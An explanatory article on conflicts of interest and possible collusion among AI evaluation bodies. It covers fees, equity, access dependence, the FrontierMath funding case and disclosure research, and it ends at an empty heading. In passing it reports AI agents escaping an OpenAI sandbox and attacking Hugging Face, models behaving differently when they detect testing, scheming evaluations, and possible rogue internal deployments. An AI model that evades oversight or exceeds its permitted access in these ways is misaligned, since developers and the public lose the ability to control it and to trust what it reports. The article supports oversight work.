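# Conflicts of interest and collusion among independent AI evaluation bodies

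## Who evaluates frontier AI, and who checks the evaluators

Independent AI evaluation bodies, or evaluators, examine AI systems built by other companies, called developers, or review the developers' evidence that those systems are safe. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, which come from a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments, customers and the public cannot inspect these models themselves, so they depend on what evaluators report.

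Evaluators' reports are worth little if the evaluators are not free to give bad news. A conflict of interest threatens that freedom. It exists when a secondary interest could unduly influence a professional judgment, whether or not it does. Collusion is an agreement, spoken or tacit, to withhold or soften findings. Evaluators have disclosed several of their own conflicts of interest, but no published evidence shows that they have colluded.

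### What an outside evaluation consists of

The most familiar form of evaluation is a test before release. The evaluator gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyzes the responses. Some tests measure what the model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, and others measure bad behavior such as lying, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The developer can then add safeguards, postpone the release or just disclose the result. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that before releasing its o3 model in 2025, it gave outside testers early checkpoints (saved copies of a model still in development) as well as the final launch candidates.

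Evaluators usually have little time. In 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model and got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Some weaknesses would remain even with more time. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the settings tested. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly notice when they are being tested and behave differently.

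An evaluator can review a developer's risk report or safety case without running the model. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes two versions of this review. In a methodology review, the evaluator checks whether a test measures what the developer claims. For example, a quiz about pathogens may show an ability to make weapons, or only general knowledge of microbiology. In a holistic review, the evaluator follows the developer's reasoning from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough, looking for unstated assumptions and places where the developer treated a lack of evidence of risk as proof that there was none.

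METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit, combined testing and review for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as companies rather than model by model. Each developer provided its most capable internal models, the raw text of their reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers then approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

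When something has gone wrong, the evaluator's job is to investigate. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools) escaped an isolated environment at OpenAI and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood reconstructed what the agents had done. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The three investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged that the agents' judgment was significantly worse than that of human researchers.

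An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this access is meant to let the evaluator observe a model's training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff directly, and so verify whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Testing the finished model cannot show whether the company keeps them. METR and Redwood tried a limited version at OpenAI between July 21 and August 11, 2026, when each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documentation and spoke with some technical staff, but had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

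### The evaluators

Nonprofits do much of this work. Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI, at first as a project of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. METR is best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own. Apollo Research specializes in scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. A typical entry in its list of evaluations, *Scheming research*, is a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. Transluce, another nonprofit, is assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends.

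Commercial evaluators range from startups to Accenture, a consultancy with about 799,000 employees and one of the largest in the world. Vals AI builds benchmarks for tasks in particular industries. Irregular tests the security of frontier models, but evaluators can also create risk. The headline of ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* attributes incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations at Irregular. Accenture entered the field by buying Faculty, an AI company that had already tested models for leading developers, and has a separate commercial partnership with Anthropic.

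The main government institutes that evaluate frontier AI are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 letting the US institute test new models before and after release, and that the two institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November. Government institutes are not guaranteed access to models. ITPro reported that Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK institute in 2026, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

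Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for government-licensed evaluators, told NPR that the whole field consists of "a few dozens" of organizations worldwide. His estimate is rough. Nobody has published an agreed count, and the total depends on whether one includes university groups. Probably far fewer can work on unreleased frontier models. METR, one of the most prominent evaluators, had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

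AI evaluators are raising money faster than they are hiring people. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, as CNBC (2026) reported. The later figure is about five times the earlier one and covers half the time, but the comparison somewhat overstates the growth, because the earlier figure comes from a tax filing and the later one counts commitments that donors may pay out over several years. METR has still struggled to hire enough researchers, as Barnes acknowledged in an interview cited in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million.

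### The commitments of September 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised embedded evaluation, which had until then been an experiment. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower development of frontier models and pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same, with "employee-like access". Six days later, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, which Anthropic describes as funding capacity for independent evaluation and Accenture describes more broadly as funding AI safety. It is therefore unclear how much of the money will pay for evaluators.

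On September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", but a developer that ignored it would face embarrassment, not a legal penalty.

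Neither the pledges nor the accord settled who should pay. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly because it considers the work urgent, but says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. It has also discussed pilots with METR that METR would fund itself, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out a minimum standard for independence. Under that standard, a frontier developer may not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make payment depend on its findings.

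Access was narrower in practice than Altman's phrase had suggested. On November 16, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyzes the internal workings of models, as its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Extracts collected by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* show that the assessors' terms differ considerably.

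| Evaluator | Subject | Extent | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
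| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Researchers embedded with their own analysis software | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces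 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both positions. The criticism and the reply are compatible, as Apollo's team has far more to work with than SecureBio had in its four days but much less than an employee has.

Reporting is the least settled area. OpenAI's published principles for outside assessors include time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is a reasonable precaution for a security flaw, but it also gives the developer some control over timing. Anthropic could review and edit the public summary of METR's unpaid assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, while METR approved the final text (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Apollo may publish what an OpenAI employee told its staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement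 or Apollo can establish the point independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so.

### Two relations

All of these terms govern an unequal relationship between an evaluator and a developer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. An evaluator that offends a developer risks losing access to the next model.

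Evaluators also have reasons to go easy on one another, though these differ from their reasons to please developers. METR cannot cut off Apollo's access to OpenAI, and Apollo does not pay METR's salaries. But evaluators write reports together, some share offices or funders, and because the field is so small, they are also the people best qualified to find mistakes in one another's work. Reforms aimed at developers may not change this. If governments paid for every evaluation from a common fund, evaluators would have less reason to please the companies they test but just as much reason to go easy on colleagues.

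Evaluators can check each other's work by rerunning tests. The Frontier Model Forum considers replication most valuable for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold, and reports that it often exposes errors in how the original team carried out its own procedure. The second team needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts, the scoring rules and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. If the model is unreleased, only the developer can provide it. SecureBio had access to an OpenAI checkpoint for four days, and a second laboratory could not test that checkpoint unless OpenAI made it available again. A test on the released model may give a different result because the model has changed. Even with the same checkpoint, two honest runs can differ because a frontier model does not always answer the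 same question in the same way.

Reviewing a colleague's report takes less equipment, but redactions limit what the reviewer can check. After their pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood delivered a 61-page report to the company and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it, and the agreement barred the evaluators from independently disclosing what had been removed. An outside reviewer can therefore check the summary's reasoning but not the evidence behind it. Similarly, METR acknowledged that the public version of its investigation into how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research lacks some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. thezvi quotes this acknowledgement in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A reader who finds such a report too mild cannot tell whether the evaluator softened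 it or the developer cut the harsher parts.

Two evaluators could also investigate the same incident separately and compare their accounts. The Hugging Face investigation involved two organizations, but they worked as one team from the same records, so neither independently checked the other. A second team would have needed its own invitation from OpenAI, its own days on site and access to the same internal logs. Developers have a commercial reason to refuse a second team. Reuters reported that they fear evaluators working inside the company could carry proprietary information to rivals. Accenture, for example, plans to do similar work for other developers. Each additional team increases that risk.

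A body with legal authority could demand the records and keep them confidential, as inspectors do in other industries. AI evaluation has few such bodies so far. Kalkar and colleagues judge that the organizations that might set standards, accredit evaluators or settle disputes between them are still at an early stage. California, however, has passed a law under which the state will designate qualified evaluators. Until such bodies are working, an evaluator that wants to check another evaluator's confidential findings must first ask the developer.

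## Conflicts of interest: money, access and side business

An evaluator that has to ask a developer for models and records has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The evaluator may also charge the developer a fee or sell it other services. Each of these creates a conflict of interest, a problem that medicine and other professions had debated for decades before frontier AI testing began.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

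Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, gave a widely used definition of conflict of interest in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, a 1993 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He defined it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as income, tends to unduly influence a professional's judgment about the primary interest they are supposed to serve, such as a patient's health or the validity of a study. For an AI evaluator, the primary interest is an accurate report on the system or company it examines. Secondary interests might include next year's contract or early access to the next model.

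Most secondary interests are legitimate. Doctors have to earn a living, and evaluators need models to test. Thompson objected only when such an interest carried too much weight in a professional decision. He thought rules should keep these interests from dominating decisions, or appearing to, but did not expect rules to eliminate them.

Because the definition describes circumstances, anyone can establish that a conflict exists without knowing the person's motives. Outsiders can seldom tell whether money swayed a particular judgment, so it is more practical to regulate the circumstances than to investigate each decision. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its cases, and people do not take this as an admission of bias. Journalists have a similar custom of disclosing their conflicts. Mother Jones ended its critical article about OpenAI's embedded assessors by disclosing that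 its parent organization has sued OpenAI. The lawsuit is a reason to check the article's claims carefully, but it does not make any of them false.

People often confuse conflicts of interest with bias, which is a slant in the judgment itself and can exist with nothing to gain. An evaluator who has worried about AI catastrophe for ten years may see more danger in an ambiguous transcript than a colleague would, even if neither has money at stake. Dependence means needing something that another party controls. A nonprofit evaluator depends on its donors and on the developers that give it access, but it reports only on the developers, so depending on them creates the more direct conflict. Corruption requires someone to trade an honest judgment for a benefit. An evaluator that accepts a fee has a conflict of interest even if it reports everything it finds, and it becomes corrupt if it deletes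 a finding to keep the fee.

Thompson judged the severity of a conflict of interest by how likely the secondary interest was to influence the decision and how much harm would follow if it did. Conflicts in AI evaluation are severe by both criteria, because evaluators have to use a lot of discretion, for example in deciding whether a model that broke a rule was scheming or just confused, and the people who rely on their reports can rarely repeat the work.

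### Fees from the company under evaluation

OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, either directly, by subsidizing their use of its models, or both, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some assessors decline because of their own policies. OpenAI argues that evaluators need stable funding and says that no payment depends on the results.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that AI evaluation should model itself on larger, established industries in which evaluators receive fair compensation. Apollo says it therefore generally asks its clients for a fair market price. A market price for a defined piece of work is easier to inspect than a gift or other informal support, because other firms' prices show roughly what the work should cost.

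A promise that pay will not depend on the results covers only the current job, however. The evaluator may still hope for another contract, and the developer decides whether to offer one. If a developer pays the full agreed fee for a harsh report and then hires someone else for its next model, it has kept its promise, but other evaluators may conclude that a harsh report could lose them future work. Nobody has shown that OpenAI chooses assessors this way. The risk comes from letting the company under evaluation do the hiring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and calls for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

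Contract terms can do more damage to an evaluator's independence than the fee. In 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements, in which it calls the evaluator a "supplier". The supplier may use its work for non-commercial research but needs OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit it to those grounds. Apollo's newer terms as an embedded assessor are better in this respect, since OpenAI cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable.

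The same excerpts define confidential information to include the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. An evaluator bound by that clause would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what it had agreed to, including whether OpenAI could block publication. OpenAI eased the problem by publishing the excerpts, but readers still rely on a developer to reveal the terms on which outsiders examine it.

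### Shares in the developer

Shares can create a stronger conflict of interest than fees, because a fee is a fixed sum while the value of a share depends on how well the developer does. An evaluator's employee who owns shares in a developer could lose money if an unfavorable report delays a release or frightens customers, even if the developer never learned about the shares and put no pressure on anyone.

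The problem is hard to avoid when evaluators hire from developers, which commonly pay staff partly in equity that they may keep when they leave. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel departing employees' earned equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity, and the company dropped the provision. Someone who leaves a developer to work for an evaluator would ordinarily want their shares to rise, and the episode shows how equity could also give the developer leverage over them. The episode concerned employees in general, and it is not evidence that any evaluator softened a report.

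Apollo Research handles shareholdings by recusing anyone it considers to have a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. This protects the evaluation with little disruption if the team is large, but in a small team, the person with the shares may be the one who knows the developer's systems best. Recusal also depends on staff declaring what they own, and Apollo's published norms do not include a public register of holdings.

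The owners of a commercial evaluator can have a similar interest without owning any of the developer's stock. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't acquired. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire's owners value its independence, at least commercially. But a company that has received such an offer knows that the developer may make another, and a damaging public report could hurt the negotiations. thezvi also thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. If so, the conflict matters less, because the public would not be relying on Goodfire for a verdict on OpenAI.

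### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a joint business group, Tom's Guide reported. The group encourages large companies to use Anthropic's tools. Nine months later, Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture now has one team that helps sell Anthropic's models and another, led by Faculty, that looks for risks in them.

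This is a clear conflict of interest because a serious safety finding could put off the customers that the joint group is trying to win. NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged the potential conflict. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

Anthropic presents Accenture's experience helping businesses and governments deploy AI as a qualification, and argues that it informs Accenture's approach to safety. The argument has some force, because an evaluator that has seen how companies use these models may think of failures that a research laboratory would miss. But Accenture could bring that experience to an evaluation without running a joint sales effort with the developer, for instance by evaluating a different developer.

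Accenture's size reduces some conflicts of interest and adds others. A consultancy with hundreds of thousands of employees can survive the loss of one client, whereas a small evaluator might not. Its two teams can also work separately, but the same senior executives ultimately answer for both, and a large firm has more kinds of business to protect. Accenture's planned work for other developers, which ITPro reported, should make it less dependent on Anthropic. Those developers may look at how Accenture treats Anthropic, though, before giving the firm access.

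The partnership appears to meet the ownership condition in the open letter that researchers signed on the day of the announcement, since Anthropic does not own Accenture. But the joint group looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the letter, as quoted by AFP, rules out. Accenture could argue that the group is too small a part of its revenue to be significant, since the quoted passage sets no threshold. That defense would be weak if the group matters to the people who run it. The letter also bars payments that depend on the findings, and neither company has announced one.

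The signatories' standard is strict about commercial ties because evaluators don't need them to do their work, as they do access. Anthropic could end this conflict by choosing a firm that has no other business with it, or Accenture could end it by leaving the joint group, and neither step would make the evaluation technically harder.

### Dependence on access

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on their cooperation. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR said that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of companies' computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR reports on its website that it uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers measure and price the use of a model). It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would disrupt more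 than one report.

METR also works repeatedly with the same companies. Its *Updates* list six published reviews or tests involving Anthropic between March and early November 2026, including a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 and a three-week attempt to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Such work is possible only with Anthropic's cooperation. Repeated work with a company helps evaluators understand its systems, but it also means that METR is usually either working with Anthropic or likely to want something from it soon.

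METR's *Frontier Risk Report* provides the clearest evidence of how this affects an evaluator. METR let each company leave the pilot without readers learning that it had taken part, as long as the company had not yet approved non-public information for the report. A company could therefore withdraw if it disliked how the assessment was going. Four companies stayed, and readers cannot tell whether any others left. If companies with more worrying results were more likely to leave, the report would make the industry look safer than it is. METR has not said that any company left.

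METR told readers about a company's redactions only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgment was subjective. It did not specifically note the redaction of some interesting details that supported its main claims.

METR disclosed how its conflict of interest had changed its work, which most organizations don't do when they disclose a conflict. It said the need for good working relationships had affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions such as how hard to resist redactions. METR had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

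These admissions establish influence, which goes beyond a conflict of interest, but they do not establish misconduct. Any careful author might drop a weak and marginal claim, and METR says it stands by its conclusions. Those conclusions were not especially favorable to the companies. METR judged that their internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the report as a whole. Still, the choices METR described all favored the companies, and outsiders would not have known about them if METR had not disclosed them.

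Other evaluators describe similar pressure. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, said the companies have all the bargaining power and "can almost dictate terms". He thinks only laws requiring outside evaluation would change this.

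The terms of OpenAI's embedded program support Kokotajlo's description. In October 2026, METR proposed that outside investigators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The following month, it accepted an assessment that OpenAI itself called less expansive than the proposal. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also gets to approve individual members of its assessors' teams. Vetting people who will see trade secrets is reasonable, but the same power would let a developer keep out a researcher who had embarrassed it before. METR had little to bargain with, because if it had held out for the access it had proposed, it would have learned nothing about the training run.

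An evaluator with enough donations could pay for its own computing and would no longer need free tokens, but it would still need a company's consent to test an unreleased model.

### Undisclosed funding: FrontierMath

METR's readers at least know about its conflicts, but OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public only after people had begun to rely on the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath in November 2024 as a standard test of AI models on original mathematics problems, which can take specialists hours or days. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support the same day in a revised version of its paper.

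In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch complained on the online forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them and that Epoch had held back a separate set of problems to check for this. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the o3 score was genuine but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the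 released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems.

The case involved three separate problems. OpenAI's funding was a conflict of interest for Epoch, though it might have been acceptable if everyone had known about it. Because the funding was kept secret, the mathematicians could not decide whether they wanted to help build a test for OpenAI. OpenAI's access to the solutions affected the test directly, and disclosure alone could not have fixed that. Only a held-back set of problems could show whether o3 did equally well on questions whose answers OpenAI had never seen.

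### What the evaluators' rules forbid

Evaluators have since published more of their own rules. They agree that pay must not depend on what the evaluator finds, but disagree about much else.

METR has the strictest rules on money. Donors provide most of its income, and it says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. METR aims to mitigate conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports on the companies concerned. The donation ban, as worded, does not mention the companies' investors, who have at least as much to lose from a damaging report as employees do. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence over its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reported.

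Apollo accepts fees for evaluations but refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from any organization it evaluates or expects to evaluate. METR, by contrast, does not let developers pay for evaluations but accepts free computing from them, which it uses for other research.

The AEF-1 standard covers conflicts of interest, access and transparency. SecureBio, which helped write it, describes how it applies the standard. SecureBio asks some for-profit companies to cover the cost of an assessment, does the work without payment for others, and states in every public report which arrangement applies. It never accepts funding that depends on results or lets a developer exercise organizational or financial control over its work, and it discloses other conflicts relevant to the assessment. A developer may identify confidential business information for redaction but has no authority to hide unfavorable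 results. When SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues propose that a future profession of AI auditors have mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors. The cooling-off period stops people from auditing a former employer too soon, and from going easy on a company that might soon hire them. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the paper's many authors, so some of the people who would be subject to the rules helped propose them.

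| | METR | Apollo Research | SecureBio, applying AEF-1 | Brundage and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for evaluations | Takes no company money; accepts free tokens | Generally asks for market-rate fees; forbids pay that depends on the outcome | Sometimes asks for costs; forbids pay that depends on results | Explore alternatives to payment by the company |
| Other funding | Forbids donations by or directed by frontier company employees | Forbids other grants and investments from companies it evaluates | Forbids financial or organizational control by developers | Disclose financial relationships |
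| Staff with a financial interest | Mitigate where possible, disclose what remains | Recusal from that evaluation | Disclose conflicts relevant to the assessment | Cooling-off periods for job moves |
| Disclosure to readers | Unmitigated conflicts | None among its published conflict rules | Funding or lack of it, and other relevant conflicts | Mandatory for financial relationships |

Even well-meaning organizations can set opposite rules on donations from AI company employees. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author and a former OpenAI policy chief, founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI. It accepts donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies (Fortune, 2026). METR's rule would require it to refuse such donations from current employees. Brundage argues that these donors know the companies' problems and want more accountability.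 He may be right about the donors he has, but a current employee may also own shares in the company, and an outsider cannot easily tell which interest will prevail. Under its rule, METR does not have to guess, but it turns away some people who sincerely want stricter evaluation.

None of these rules forbids dependence on access, since an evaluator with no access would have little to evaluate. Developers could reduce the conflict of interest by promising access in advance for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator reports. Without such a promise, evaluators can only negotiate the best terms they can and tell readers how far those terms fall short.

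### Whether disclosure works

SecureBio disclosed that it had only four business days to assess OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, instead of the 20 or more that AEF-1 often considers necessary. It also said that it had reduced the scope of the assessment, as NPR reported. Readers who saw only a conclusion about Astra's biological capabilities might reasonably have assumed that SecureBio had run every test it wanted. From the disclosure, readers can see that a lack of alarming results could partly reflect a lack of time, although they can't know what SecureBio would have found with more time.

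Telling people about a conflict can also backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, *Journal of Legal Studies*, 2005) tested this by asking participants to estimate the value of coins in six jars. The estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but got advice from another participant who had examined it closely. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed high. Some of the estimators whose advisers had this reason to exaggerate were told about it, and the others were not.

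| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by an average of $4 more. Estimators who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and guessed about $6.00 below it, compared with about $3.35 below for those who didn't know. But this larger adjustment did not fully offset the added exaggeration, so their guesses ended up $1.33 higher, and they earned less than the estimators who had received no warning.

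The researchers offered two explanations for the advisers' behavior. Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount their advice. They may also have felt morally free to exaggerate once the estimators had fair warning. The estimators knew the direction of the slant but not its size, and readers of AI evaluations often face the same problem. When an evaluator admits that it has a reason to stay cordial with developers, readers still can't tell how much worse the model might be than the report suggests. SecureBio's disclosure is more useful because readers can compare four days with 20.

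The effect should be weaker in AI evaluation than in the experiment. The advisers were strangers who gave advice about jars of coins and had no professional reputation to lose. Evaluators publish under their own names, and other researchers may contradict them once a model is public. The study is still a reason to worry that disclosure could distort evaluators' reports, but nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI evaluators, so the size of any distortion is unknown.

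The best argument for disclosure is that people with more knowledge or power can respond to a conflict even if ordinary readers do not correct for it. The estimators in the experiment could not call a journalist or consult another adviser, but an AI evaluator's disclosure can reach competitors, reporters, regulators and large customers. Fortune reports Brundage's view that businesses buying AI models may demand audits and that insurers might require them too. Such buyers could reject an audit by a firm with a commercial stake in the developer, or insist on a longer test.

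Some third parties have already used evaluators' disclosures. NPR compared SecureBio's four days of testing with the AEF-1 standard and reported METR's conflicts of interest to a general audience. So far, though, the people best placed to act on these disclosures have mostly been able only to criticize. For example, readers could learn from SecureBio that its test was too short, but only OpenAI could have extended it.

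## Collusion, mutual leniency and shared error

Other evaluators are better placed than most readers to judge a disclosure like SecureBio's, because they know what a rushed biology test leaves out. But if several evaluators examine the same AI model or read one another's reports and never contradict each other, readers can't tell from that alone whether the reports are sound or the evaluators are protecting each other. The lack of disagreement could have at least six causes.

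### Six causes of silence

When a second evaluator doesn't contradict an earlier report, the report may have been correct, or both evaluators may have made the same mistake, which is shared error. An evaluator that did spot a mistake may owe the developer a duty of confidentiality, or may have dropped its doubts out of deference to a respected peer. In mutual leniency, evaluators spare each other criticism because each expects the same in return, without anyone proposing it as they would in an explicit bargain.

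Only the bargain and mutual leniency are collusion, because in both the evaluators agree, if only tacitly, to hold back what others trusted them to report. Shared error and deference involve no agreement. Confidentiality does, but it usually covers things readers never expected to see. An evaluator misleads nobody if it announces that it will leave out the details of security flaws and then does so. A contract that lets the developer cut an unfavorable result is much closer to collusion if readers don't know about it.

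A one-sided favor is not collusion either. A reviewer who goes easy on a friend's report, without any hint from the friend or hope of a favor in return, has written a biased review. The harm to the public is the same, but the remedy differs. Replacing the reviewer fixes a bias, but two evaluators who have agreed to go easy on each other may continue the arrangement on their next project.

Parties can collude before there is a finding to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes an agreement to misreport what a supervisor found from an agreement, made beforehand, that the supervisor will stop looking. An AI evaluator that had agreed not to look would be very hard to catch. Its files would contain no suppressed result, and if it had only four days for the work, a test it skipped on purpose would look just like one it had no time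 to run.

| Cause | What happened | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first report | There was no mistake to find | Teams with quite different methods get the same result |
| Shared error | Both evaluators missed the fault | A team with different methods finds it, and neither evaluator's notes mention it |
| Confidentiality | The second evaluator saw the fault but could not discuss it | A contract forbids comment, and criticism appears once the information is public |
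| Deference | The second evaluator talked itself out of its doubts | Its notes change after it reads the first report |
| Mutual leniency | Each evaluator spared the other | Private notes are harsher than public comments, mainly about peers who could retaliate |
| Explicit bargain | The evaluators agreed on silence | Messages, payments or testimony |

An evaluator's private notes are the main evidence of why its published report lacks criticism. If the notes contain no criticism either, the evaluator had nothing to criticize or missed the fault, and only a new test can settle which. If the notes contain criticism that the report doesn't, the evaluator removed it, and the notes may suggest why. A lawyer's warning about a contract would suggest confidentiality, while a remark that the other team reviews "us" next month would suggest leniency.

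Outsiders who cannot read the notes could compare how much an evaluator says about different peers. If it is silent because of confidentiality, it should say equally little about all of them, whether or not it has ties to them, but if it is being lenient, it should say less about evaluators that will later review its own work. The comparison is suggestive at best, since an evaluator may honestly think more highly of people it chose to work with.

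### What evaluators may not discuss

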